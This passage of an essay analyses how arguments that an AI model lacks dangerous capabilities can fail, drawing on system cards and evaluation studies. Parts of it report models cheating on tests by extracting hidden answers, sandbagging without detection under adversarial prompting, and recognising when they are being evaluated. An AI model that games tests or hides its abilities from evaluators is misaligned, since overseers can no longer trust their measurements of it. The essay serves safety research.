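# Common causes of failure among the subclaims of AI capability safety arguments

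## What does an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability consist of?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from outside AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* lists civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, rail and healthcare among the industries that use it. A safety case does more than a test report because its writer has to write down and justify each step from the results to a conclusion, for example from a low score on a hacking test to the claim that the model is safe to release.

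Suppose the worry is that a criminal will get an AI model to write attack software. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three replies. The developer can argue that the model could not write the software even with every safeguard switched off (an inability argument). It can argue that the model could write the software, but that filters, refusals and account checks will stop the criminal from getting it (an argument from safeguards, or "control"). Or it can argue that the model has the skill but will reliably decline to use it for harm (an argument from trustworthiness).

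An inability argument is the simplest of these to make, and if it is sound, it holds even if a criminal defeats the filters. Developers have also relied on it most, often without writing it out. The AI Security Institute observes that anyone who cites a poor score on a dangerous-capability test as reassurance is implicitly making this argument. The Institute expects that arguments from safeguards will usually still need some claim of inability, for instance that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on its own initiative.

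### From the top claim down to a test score

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument about offensive hacking, which a developer could fill in with its own tests. The argument starts with broad claims that nobody can prove directly and works down to claims narrow enough for evidence to settle, mostly through two kinds of steps. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no cyber risk" becomes a list of particular attacks, each of which the model cannot help with. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "bad at finding security flaws" becomes "scored badly on this set of flaw-finding exercises". Each step holds only under a condition, which the template records as a sideclaim, such as that the list is complete or that the exercises resemble the real work.

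The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably tie test scores to a quantity of risk. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that defenders already observe, and novel ones, which nobody can list in advance. The argument uses tests only for conventional attacks. For novel attacks, the developer commits to monitoring use after release, revising the case when something new turns up, and taking the model offline if necessary. Taking a model offline does little if anyone can download and copy its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

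On the conventional branch, the developer draws up threat models, which the template calls "risk models". Each combines a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. This person, such as an engineer or data analyst, has little or no security knowledge, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The claim that the model "cannot uplift" this person means that, even with its help, they still perform below the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. There are seven tiers in all, the highest being well-resourced nation states.

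Seven tiers of actor, combined with many kinds of attack and many targets, give more combinations than anyone could test. The template therefore requires the developer to evaluate at least the easiest threat models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that attacks that are hard for people are also hard for models. The inference would fail for a model that is bad at some simple task but good at a specialised one. Goemans and colleagues add that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know all the threat models it should consider.

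Evaluators cannot test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so the next step is to replace the real attack with proxy tasks, which are test tasks that stand in for it. The template uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so grading is easy: the solver either produces the string or does not. Each suite also needs a threshold, and the best way to set one is to have people of known skill attempt the same exercises. Even a careful human baseline is approximate, however, because volunteers in a study do not have an attacker's motives or constraints. According to the template, evaluators under commercial pressure also have a reason to pick tasks that the model does badly.

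The next component is the set of evaluation settings, which cover different routes to harm. Testers can run the model on the tasks automatically, run it with a person who offers hints, or give it to human participants and measure how much better they do with it. An experiment with participants shows how much a novice gains from using the model through a chat window, while an automated run covers an attacker who builds an agent from the model and lets it work on its own.

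The lowest level of the argument is the test result, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding suite. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers brought out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. Elicitation can fall short because the testers did less than a real attacker would, or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. To address the first problem, Goemans and colleagues ask testers in their template to keep improving prompts, tools and training until the returns diminish. Even then, some attackers will have techniques that they keep to themselves, and some, especially nation states, may have private data to train the model on. To allow for both, Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold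 conservatively enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous.

### The four subclaims

The template has several dozen claims and pieces of evidence, but it depends mostly on four subclaims, each of which can be false even when the model scores low on every test.

- *Threat-model coverage*: the developer considered every threat that matters. This is false if the model helps with a route to harm that nobody listed and that nobody therefore tested.
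- *Proxy validity*: failure on the test tasks implies failure at the real ones. This is false if the model stumbles over something peculiar to the exercises that a real attack would not involve.
- *Elicitation adequacy*: the testers drew out at least as much performance as the relevant attackers could. This is false if an attacker with better tools, more attempts or better training data gets from the same model what the testers did not.
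- *Sufficient margin*: the gap between the measured capability and the dangerous level is wide enough to cover measurement error and later improvement. This is false if real danger begins only a little above the score that the model obtained.

The template has no separate place for margin, which appears partly in the claim that the thresholds are adequate and partly in the double remedy for imperfect elicitation. Margin is supposed to absorb errors in the other three, so a margin that is large enough when elicitation was nearly complete may be far too small when elicitation was poor.

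The score is the easiest part of the argument to check, because another team can rerun the test. The four subclaims are judgements about what the score means, and they get harder to defend as models improve. The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the thresholds and possible sandbagging matter much more for a model near the threshold than for a very weak one.

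### How developers argue in 2026

Many models are now near or over some capability threshold. The arguments appear mostly in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its testing. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but rules out CB-2. The same card contains both kinds of argument, because Anthropic relies on expanded safeguards for known weapons and on the model's inability to help with novel ones.

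The inability part of the argument compares the new model with an earlier one. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because the model was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Comparison is a sensible way to save work when models arrive every few weeks, but a mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one.

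*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but expresses reservations about the evidence. Much of it came from a small number of human experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic allowed the model one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), worth about $50 at list price, while the human participants had up to two or three hours of specialist time. The review estimates that the humans received between two and ten times the resources. This casts doubt on elicitation adequacy, and testing with more computation might remove or confirm that doubt.

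Margin is even harder to judge from outside. In June, in the card reproduced as *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November it again declined to apply CB-2 to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card's text as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 two months earlier. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi accepts the decision but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because readers who don't know the threshold can't tell how far the model is from it.

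Proxy tasks have become more elaborate than capture-the-flag exercises, but they still stand in for the dangerous task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The harmless organisms stand in for harmful ones and the simulation for a real laboratory, and proxy validity requires both to be good substitutes.

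Another OpenAI release shows that a model's score can change substantially while its weights stay the same. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra scored 63.3% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge and Rosalind scored 78.3%. When OpenAI counted Rosalind's refusals as correct answers, to estimate what safety training might be hiding, its score rose to 85.0%. Only this adjusted score exceeds the company's indicative threshold of 80% for "High" capability on the test. OpenAI kept the model at High, one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. This adjustment was possible because refusals are easy to count, but no such correction exists for a model that answers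 badly because nobody found the right way to ask.

OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about hacking at its highest threshold, Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for the coming Astra model, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at that level, the first OpenAI model to reach it. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by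 experts, Astra also built an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a single file.

OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on arguments about safeguards and trustworthiness instead. Its safeguards argument was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its trustworthiness argument was that Astra never targeted the surrounding security systems in a test that tempted it to, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. Inability still matters for the same weights in biology, where OpenAI claims they fall short of Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bears on that claim because it reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Because the conditions were adversarial, this is evidence that Astra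 could sandbag but not that it does.

Anthropic similarly shifts from arguing inability to relying on safeguards when it sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's stronger safeguards as the reason the company can offer that version to everyone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) more recognisably follows the layout of a formal safety case. It sets out the case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The seventh explicitly claims threat-model coverage by stating that the threat modelling is sufficient.

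### Confidence, doubt and dependence

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but suggest in closing that developers assign probabilities instead. Confidence is the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence, so 90% confidence leaves 10% doubt. Marginal confidence is confidence in one subclaim alone, while joint confidence is confidence that all the subclaims are true together. An inability argument needs joint confidence because it fails if any subclaim is false.

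The probabilities of two separate events do not determine the probability that both happen. Suppose Anna is bringing the food to a picnic and Ben the drinks, and the host is 90% confident that each will arrive. If they travel separately and nothing connects their journeys, the host's confidence that both will arrive is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If they share a car, and only a breakdown could stop either of them, it is 90%, because they arrive together or not at all. On hearing that Ben is not coming, the host would learn nothing about Anna if they were travelling separately, but would know there will be no food if they were sharing the car. Two things are positively dependent when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely, as happens here when the shared car is a common cause.

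Developers and reviewers mostly question the subclaims of an inability argument one at a time, which doesn't reveal whether they share a cause of failure. The template attaches separate evidence to the choice of threat models, the proxy tasks and the elicitation, and a reviewer can find each of them reasonable. Yet the same people may have chosen the threats, written the tasks and decided when to stop eliciting, and the margin may depend on their estimate of how much they missed. If so, the four subclaims can fail together, and a reviewer can't tell how much confidence the whole argument deserves from separate assessments alone.

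## Which causes can make several subclaims fail together?

The nuclear industry has long studied failures that affect several components at once, because backup pumps are of little use if one cause can stop them all. Its reliability engineers describe such a failure by its root cause and its coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component failed, such as damp in a pump's motor. The coupling factor is what exposes several components to that cause, such as the pumps all being in the same damp room. Engineers can prevent the failure by drying the room or by moving one pump elsewhere. Moving the pump also protects it against hazards in that room that nobody has thought of.

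Root causes of failure in an inability argument include a wrong guess about attackers, a missing elicitation technique and a faulty test. Each becomes a common cause when the developer uses the same guess, elicitation runs or test to support several subclaims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence in a small part of the cyber template by treating its claims as independent, an assumption that fails if any coupling factor links them. They cautioned that their results were for that particular kind of argument.

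The four main technical coupling factors, from easiest to hardest to remove, are the assumptions about the attacker, the elicitation effort, the test set with its scoring rule, and the model itself. Considering another kind of attacker takes some extra analysis and testing. A second elicitation effort can take weeks of engineering, and a new test set may also need new human baselines. Nobody can replace the model, because the argument is about that model.

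### One picture of the attacker

Much of the argument in the cyber template depends on how the developer describes the attacker. The description determines which threats go on the list, because every threat model names an actor. It also sets the pass mark on the proxy tasks, which is the performance of the next tier of attacker. It even affects how much effort testers must put into elicitation, since Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for an unsophisticated attacker but expect a more thorough effort for a sophisticated one.

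One mistake about who will misuse the model can make all four subclaims false. Suppose the developer pictures a novice with $1,000, but the people who misuse the model are a small criminal group with a good engineer, $50,000 and a private collection of attack code. The group can attempt attacks that the developer left off the list as too hard for a novice. It will give the model work that the proxy tasks don't resemble, because the developer wrote those tasks with a novice in mind. It will also get more out of the model than testers who stopped at a novice's level of effort, and the margin will cover only the improvements that a novice might find.

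Overestimating the attacker's skill can be just as harmful. An expert performs well without help, so a model has to score highly before it makes an expert better. A developer that considered only experts could find the model well below that score and miss that it turns beginners into competent attackers. The template reduces this risk by requiring tests of the easiest threat models, but only if the developer has thought of the relevant beginners.

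The attacker's budget has become especially important because attackers can now get better performance from a model by paying for more tokens per task, which researchers call using more inference compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about people with few resources. An evaluator who tests at a single budget is therefore making an assumption about the attacker, perhaps without noticing. For example, Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos 5.1 about $50 of tokens in its RNA design task, but few people who were serious about misusing a biology model would stop at that amount.

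The template explicitly couples the subclaims, but their joint failure is only plausible so far. To observe it, investigators would have to trace a real attack to a model and show that its developer had ruled out that kind of attacker.

### One elicitation effort

Elicitation gives testers a score and an impression of how much higher it could have gone. When further work stops raising the score, they conclude that little is left to find. The developer sets the margin to cover whatever remains.

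The subclaims that elicitation was adequate and that the safety margin is sufficient can fail together if testers don't know about a technique that would raise the model's score. Without that technique, the score stays low, so the model looks far from the danger level. Results also flatten out early, so the remaining shortfall looks small. The developer gets no warning because its estimate of the shortfall leaves out the same technique.

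*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a finding by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a software-engineering benchmark with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If the danger level on this benchmark were 60%, a team that knew only the weaker methods would measure 33% and see a margin of 27 points. If its results had flattened out, the team might estimate that an attacker could gain another 10 points and consider the margin generous. But someone with the better methods could push the same model past the danger level.

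Starace measured the effect on newer models by varying only the scaffold, the program around a model that organises its planning, tool use and checking of its work. Five models attempted questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web browsing and reading files, under three scaffolds. One was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another had the model write a complete plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points, so the effect varies a lot between models.

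Starace worked alone and switched off the models' reasoning modes. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the tools may account for some of the 28 points. This matters less for a safety argument than for a study of scaffolds, because an attacker can change the tools too.

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffold. This prediction failed, which is the more important result for the margin. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. A developer could easily make the same reasonable guess when setting a margin, and would then leave too little room for its strongest model.

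McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern with inference compute. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets between ten and about a thousand times the usual size. Published evaluations on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question, but the team allowed 5 million. They allowed 50 million for hacking exercises and 100 million for a simulated attack on a network. Models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space and submit new answers up to 999 times.

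Larger budgets substantially raised performance in hacking, advanced mathematics, command-line tasks and the academic questions, with weaker gains elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher performance at large budgets, so a test at one fixed budget can understate each new generation's capability by more than the last. A developer that reused the shortfall measured on last year's model would set this year's margin too small. The methods were deliberately simple, so a determined attacker might gain more than the study found. However, the hacking results come only from runs in which the model learned whether it had succeeded. Attackers can often see whether a break-in worked, but they may not get that information at every step.

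The same study casts doubt on the rule that testers should continue until returns diminish. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a cap on the number of turns or a time limit can cause an apparent plateau. Testers who see such a plateau will stop, mistaking a limit of their test for a limit of the model.

Comparisons between models may be less vulnerable to poor elicitation. Ndzomga (2026), whose work Starace summarises, evaluated 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. The stable ranking gives some support to arguments such as Anthropic's that Claude Sonnet 5 is weaker than Mythos 5. It doesn't help show that the stronger model is below a threshold, because that depends on the model's absolute capability.

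Poor elicitation can also indirectly undermine threat-model coverage. If the model scores low on the easiest threats only because the testers elicited its capabilities poorly, those scores do not justify leaving the harder threats untested. Any other cause that lowers scores can have the same effect.

Researchers have repeatedly observed large elicitation gaps, mostly on ordinary benchmarks of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The claim that developers underestimate these gaps, and therefore set their margins too small, is still an inference. To test it, developers would have to record their estimate of the gap before another team tried to beat their score.

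### One test set or scoring rule

SWE-bench Verified shows how a flaw can survive in a respected test. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix for each problem, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one. The benchmark also had a safety use for OpenAI, whose *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" level in the company's risk category for model autonomy.

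In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any flaw that they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems:

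- In 35.5%, the hidden tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One test looked for a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug, while the tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

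The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, have flaws that could make even a very capable model fail them.

A developer that relied on such a benchmark to show inability would lose proxy validity, since failing an unfair test doesn't imply failure at the real task. Elicitation adequacy would also be in doubt. Testers normally refine their methods on the test tasks, and if the remaining problems are nearly unsolvable, further refinement will bring little improvement even when the methods are weak. The benchmark would also hide how much the model had improved, so the margin would look wider than it was. If all 82 problems were unsolvable, no model could score above about 84%. The best published scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI conducted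 the audit to find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the remaining failures.

Human baselines could correct part of the error. People would fail the flawed problems too, so the threshold would fall along with the model's score. This is a reason to test people on exactly the same tasks rather than rely on experts' estimates of how they would do.

The audit also found an opposite error, which inflates scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which means that these were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For an inability argument, an inflated score is the safer error because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But the two errors may not cancel out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research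 organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The scoring rule can decide the result even when the tasks are sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

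METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, partly because the suite contains few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

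Suppose a developer had set a danger level at 50 hours. Under the standard rule, the model would appear safely below that level, but under either of the other rules it would be above it, so the scoring rule determines whether there is any margin. The scoring rule also affects proxy validity, because a real attacker is not bound by the rules of an exercise. If the threat is hacking, a model that breaks into the test environment has shown a relevant skill, and marking the attempt as a failure discards that evidence. Cheating also affects elicitation. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often models cheat, and a model that spends its attempt cheating may never show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

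METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Using other evidence was right because a flaw in one scoring rule need not affect a different benchmark.

The flawed tests and the conflicting horizons were both observed in evaluations that are in use. Neither investigation traced the consequences through a complete safety case, so the step from a bad test to several false subclaims is an inference.

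### The model's own behaviour

All the tests use the same model, so if it tends to do worse whenever it recognises a test, improving one test set or adding another may not help. This tendency is the root cause, and the coupling factor is whatever makes the tests recognisable, such as unusually neat instructions or an artificial setting.

If a model deliberately underperforms, it could make the elicitation adequacy subclaim false for every test at once. The proxy validity subclaim would also be false, because the model would treat the proxy and the real task differently. Margin is an especially weak defence here. Developers size margins for ordinary measurement error, but the model could hide a large part of its ability, and developers could not tell from the score how much.

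There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three proprietary families the newest model scored highest. On a subset of the benchmarks, the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average, so many different tests share recognisable features.

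These figures come from asking the models directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither this work nor earlier work has tested. A model that was hiding its abilities could also hide its ability to recognise tests.

How often models mention being tested varies greatly. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own test environments, but notes that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this, finding that all six open-weight models it examined internally distinguished tests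 from real use.

Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is much more mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested. It also reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with open-weight reasoning models and saw at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues (2026) that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. A high recognition score is therefore poor evidence that a model is holding back.

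Much of this research also concerns whether models behave better when watched, but a safety case built on inability depends on whether they perform worse. The evidence on that question comes mainly from artificial conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team deliberately trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team misclassified three out of five models even when it could train them itself. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected came from similarly adversarial testing. Both results show that hidden underperformance is possible and can be hard to detect, but they don't measure how often ordinary models underperform of their own accord on dangerous-capability tests. Such underperformance remains plausible but unproven.

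A model's awareness of being tested has already undermined a whole set of evaluation results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested often enough to make the evaluations unreliable. The same doubt applied to every test, which was enough for the evaluator to withhold its assessment without proof that the model had changed its behaviour.

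Testers can try to break the coupling by making tests look more like real use, or by adjusting the model's internals. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This result is encouraging, but the method requires access to the model's internals, and a tendency that researchers planted may be easier to correct than one acquired in ordinary training.

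### Which subclaims each cause can falsify

In the table, "indirectly" means that a falsely low score on the easiest threats gives the developer a reason to leave harder ones untested.

| Coupling factor | Threat-model coverage | Proxy validity | Elicitation adequacy | Sufficient margin | Observed | Only plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cyber template bases all these choices on one description | A wrong description defeats a real inability argument |
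| Elicitation effort | Indirectly | No | Yes | Yes | Better methods raise some scores by almost 30 points | Developers underestimate the shortfall and set margins too small |
| Test set or scoring rule | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests reject correct answers; one model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours | The flaw leads testers to stop eliciting too early |
| The model's behaviour | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models recognise tests well above chance | Ordinary models underperform across dangerous-capability tests |

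Each of these causes can make the margin too small just when another subclaim depends on it. The causes can also occur together, particularly if a single team makes all the choices under time pressure. Weak elicitation, unfair tests and deliberate underperformance all lower the score, so a margin large enough for any one of them might be too small for two. A developer would do better to base its margin on evidence that its own testers did not produce, such as the largest improvement other teams have achieved on comparable models.

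## Does dependence raise or lower confidence in the whole argument?

Dependence can raise or lower confidence. In the picnic example, a shared car raised the host's confidence in a complete meal from 81% to 90%. But if Anna and Ben each bring enough food for everybody, the host's confidence that people will eat falls from 99% to 90% when they share a car, because one breakdown stops both. If the host assumed the road was open when putting 90% confidence in each guest, all these figures are too high. All three situations occur in inability arguments.

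### When the argument needs every subclaim

Suppose a reviewer has 90% confidence in each of the four subclaims, and the argument fails if any of them is false. Imagine 100 equally likely scenarios, all consistent with what the reviewer knows. Each subclaim is false in ten of them. Joint confidence is the share of scenarios in which all four are true, and it depends on how often the subclaims are false in the same scenarios.

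In the best case, all four subclaims fail in the same ten scenarios. The other 90 survive, so joint confidence is 0.9. It can't be higher, because any one subclaim rules out ten scenarios by itself. In the worst case, no two subclaims ever fail together. They then rule out 40 different scenarios, and joint confidence is 0.6. It can't be lower, because four sets of ten can't cover more than 40 scenarios. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For *n* subclaims with confidences c₁ to cₙ:

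max(0, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint confidence ≤ the smallest of c₁, …, cₙ

The lower bound is also called the "sum of doubts" because it equals one minus the sum of the doubts. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that, without information about dependence, the separate confidences determine only this interval.

If the four subclaims are independent, joint confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.656, which is much closer to the floor of 0.6 than to the ceiling of 0.9. It is near the floor because two or more subclaims fail together in only about five of the 100 scenarios, so most failures occur in different scenarios, as they do in the worst case. Positive dependence can therefore raise joint confidence by up to about 0.24, while negative dependence can lower it by less than 0.06.

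By the chain rule of probability, joint confidence equals confidence in the first subclaim, times confidence in the second given that the first is true, times confidence in the third given that the first two are true, and so on. Suppose the reviewer has 90% confidence in the first of four subclaims, and the truth of the earlier subclaims raises confidence in each later one to 96%. Joint confidence is then 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.80.

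In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Zhenpeng Li (2026) measured this kind of dependence in a two-stage security system. A language model first classified network traffic and then identified the variant of any attack. The chain failed if either stage omitted the right answer from its set of possible answers. Across six models and two datasets, the correlation between the two stages' failures averaged about 0.30, although it was near zero on one dataset and as high as 0.78 on the other. In Li's worked example, where each stage fails 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 9.75% if the failures are independent and 8.33% if their correlation is 0.30.

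With three or more subclaims, the chance of at least one failure can be higher than under independence even when every pair of failures is positively correlated. In Li's example, it is 0.96 rather than 0.875. The benefit of dependence is guaranteed only under a stronger condition called association, which means roughly that evidence of failure in one group of subclaims never lowers the chance of failure in another. A single cause that makes every subclaim more likely to fail satisfies this condition, provided nothing else connects them. A fixed testing budget may violate it, because a developer that spends more of the budget on realistic tasks improves proxy validity but has less left for elicitation.

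Positive dependence raises joint confidence without making the individual subclaims more reliable. If four subclaims each have a 10% chance of being false, the expected number of false subclaims is 0.4 whatever the dependence between them. Positive dependence concentrates the failures in fewer scenarios, where more subclaims tend to be false at once.

### When one subclaim covers for another

The argument strictly needs all four subclaims, but its conclusion can still be true if elicitation fell short and the margin is wide enough to cover the shortfall. When the margin acts as a backup in this way, the conclusion is in danger only if both fail. If each has a 0.1 probability of failing, the probability that both fail is 0.01 if they are independent and 0.1 if they always fail together.

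Even moderate dependence can lower confidence considerably by making joint failures more likely. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers two checkers who each miss a fault with probability p. The chance that both miss it rises linearly with the correlation between their misses, from p² at zero correlation to p at perfect correlation. If p is 0.1, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the chance of a double miss from 1% to 3.7%.

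Li applies the same example to both roles. The correlation that cut the chain's chance of failure by 15% would, if the two stages backed each other up, make a double failure 6.7 times as likely, raising it from 0.25% to 1.67%. Both changes are about 1.4 percentage points, because when more failures coincide, the chance that at least one stage fails drops by as much as the chance that both fail rises. The relative harm to a backup is much greater because its chance of failure started so small.

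The effect on the whole argument is easiest to see by giving threat-model coverage and proxy validity 90% confidence each and keeping them independent of everything else. Joint confidence then depends on how elicitation and margin are related:

| | Elicitation and margin fail independently | They always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The argument needs both | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| Either one is enough | 0.802 | 0.729 |

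Dependence raises confidence in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row. The right-hand figures are equal because a margin that fails whenever elicitation fails adds no protection. A developer that treats its margin as a backup is relying on the 0.802. That figure can stop applying if its testers don't know about an elicitation technique, because this both keeps the score low and hides the shortfall.

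*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers who use several safety techniques in case some fail (defence in depth) should often prefer a technique with its own failure modes to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances as the others. The same reasoning applies to margins. Suppose elicitation has a 10% chance of failing. If a rough margin has a 20% chance of failing and its errors are independent of the testers' errors, the chance that both fail is 2%. If a more careful margin has a 10% chance of failing but rests on the testers' own estimate of what they missed, and always fails when they do, the chance that both fail is 10%.

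### When the separate figures leave out the shared cause

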